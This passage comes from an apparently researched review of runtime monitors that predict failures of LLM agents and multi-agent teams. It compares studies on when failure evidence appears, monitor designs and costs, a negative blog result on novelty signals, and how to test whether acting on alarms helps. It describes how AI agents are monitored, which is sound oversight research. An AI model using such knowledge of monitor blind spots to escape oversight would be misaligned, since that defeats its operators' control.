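*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang et al., 2026) suggests that failures may be recognized late because few turns in a run are clearly relevant to the failure, and the first of these tends to come late. Three language models read failed runs from three sets of dialogues and two sets of single-agent tasks, and rated each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. Only 4.7–11.3% of turns averaged at least 4, and the first of these came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the run. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

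The raters saw the whole run, so they may have overlooked faint early signs or given too much weight to the end. Their ratings show where a reader sees the failure, and software might be able to predict it earlier.

PrefixGuard's alarms came much earlier. In the failures it caught at the unlimited horizon, the average alarm came 20–39% of the way through the run, depending on the benchmark (calculated as 1 − (lead ÷ share caught)). The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if clear evidence usually appears after the halfway point, alarms this early are more likely to reflect the task or the model than an error in the run.

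When only a few turns carry evidence, averaging a monitor's readings over all turns dilutes them, just as summing five signals dilutes the only one that responds. Baidya and colleagues' monitor therefore gives each turn a risk score and a weight, multiplies them, and keeps the highest results. It combines these with a second prediction based on the whole run so far. With the same kind of threshold, this method raised the best accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on two sets of dialogues but by only about 2 on the agent tasks.

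Their monitor also needs far less computation than a large language model. Running GPT-5.2 as the monitor cost $0.01–0.03 per turn, while the small monitor cost less than $0.00003. At those rates, checking the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident would cost roughly $700–2,100 with GPT-5.2 and less than $2.10 with the small monitor.

### A signal that pointed the wrong way

JEONSEWON's blog post *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed* describes the most direct test of loops and falling novelty in teams, an experiment on logs from seven software frameworks for agent teams. The post is a self-report without peer review and doesn't give the number of runs. However, the developer set the signals, the data split and the criterion for success, an AUROC of at least 0.80, before looking at the results.

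The first signal measured cycles in the messages between agents, giving more weight to cycles that added little information. The second measured how quickly successive steps became less novel. Both used only data from the run so far. The resulting AUROC was about 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

Each run's score was the highest value it reached, so longer runs had more chances to score high. The correlation between score and run length was 0.86. When JEONSEWON replaced the maximum with the mean, this correlation changed to −0.27 and the AUROC fell to 0.42. The direction reversed, with novelty declining more in successful runs than in failed ones, by a small but statistically significant amount.

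The likely reason is that novelty also falls when a team has found the answer and is finishing its work. The developer concluded that a better signal would be whether a particular step repeats existing information, which is what the second check in IBM's loop-detecting cascade tests.

The test had serious weaknesses. Language models had supplied the success and failure labels, which disagreed with human labels about a third of the time. If a share e of labels is wrong at random and the two classes are equally large, the measured AUROC is

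$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5+(1-2e)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

With e = 1/3, even a perfect signal would score only 0.67, so no signal could reach the target of 0.80. Random label errors can hide a useful signal by pulling its score towards 0.5, but they would not reverse its direction. The labels also described tasks rather than individual runs, so they were even less suitable for judging whether a particular run was failing.

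The test of message loops was even weaker, because only one of the seven frameworks recorded the sender and recipient of each message. The result is therefore evidence against using a general decline in novelty as a warning signal, but it provides little evidence about message loops.

### Earlier knowledge and useful action

The studies differ in what they show about timing and about the value of acting on an alarm.

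| Study | System | Earlier than the final result? | Benefit from acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Team of three | Yes, in 56 of 67 failures | Ten-task pilot, inconclusive |
| Zhang and colleagues | Teams, many with two roles | Yes, but not before the decisive error | Not measured in the main experiments |
| Huang and colleagues | Single agents | Yes, with long leads | Left to future work |
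| Lin and colleagues | Single agents | Sometimes, but often late | Fewer tokens in replayed runs, slightly fewer successes |
| Baidya and colleagues | Single agents and dialogues | Yes, with varying accuracy | Not part of the main comparison |
| JEONSEWON | Teams | No | Not tested |

Only the replay by Lin and colleagues gives a substantial estimate of a benefit, a saving in tokens rather than a better result. Old logs are enough to estimate this saving because they record what happened after the stopping point. But we can't tell from them whether a warning would have helped a team recover, since a redirected team would take steps that aren't in the log. The earlier critic experiments give reason for caution, because an accurate critic sometimes lowered the success rate.

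To test convincingly whether responding to warnings helps, an operator would have to respond to a random half of them and ignore the rest. In Li and colleagues' study, 27 of the 83 runs with a warning (33%) still ended with a usable answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an intervention that raises this share to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 120 warnings in each half. The total of 240 is nearly three times as many as the study's 165 tasks produced.
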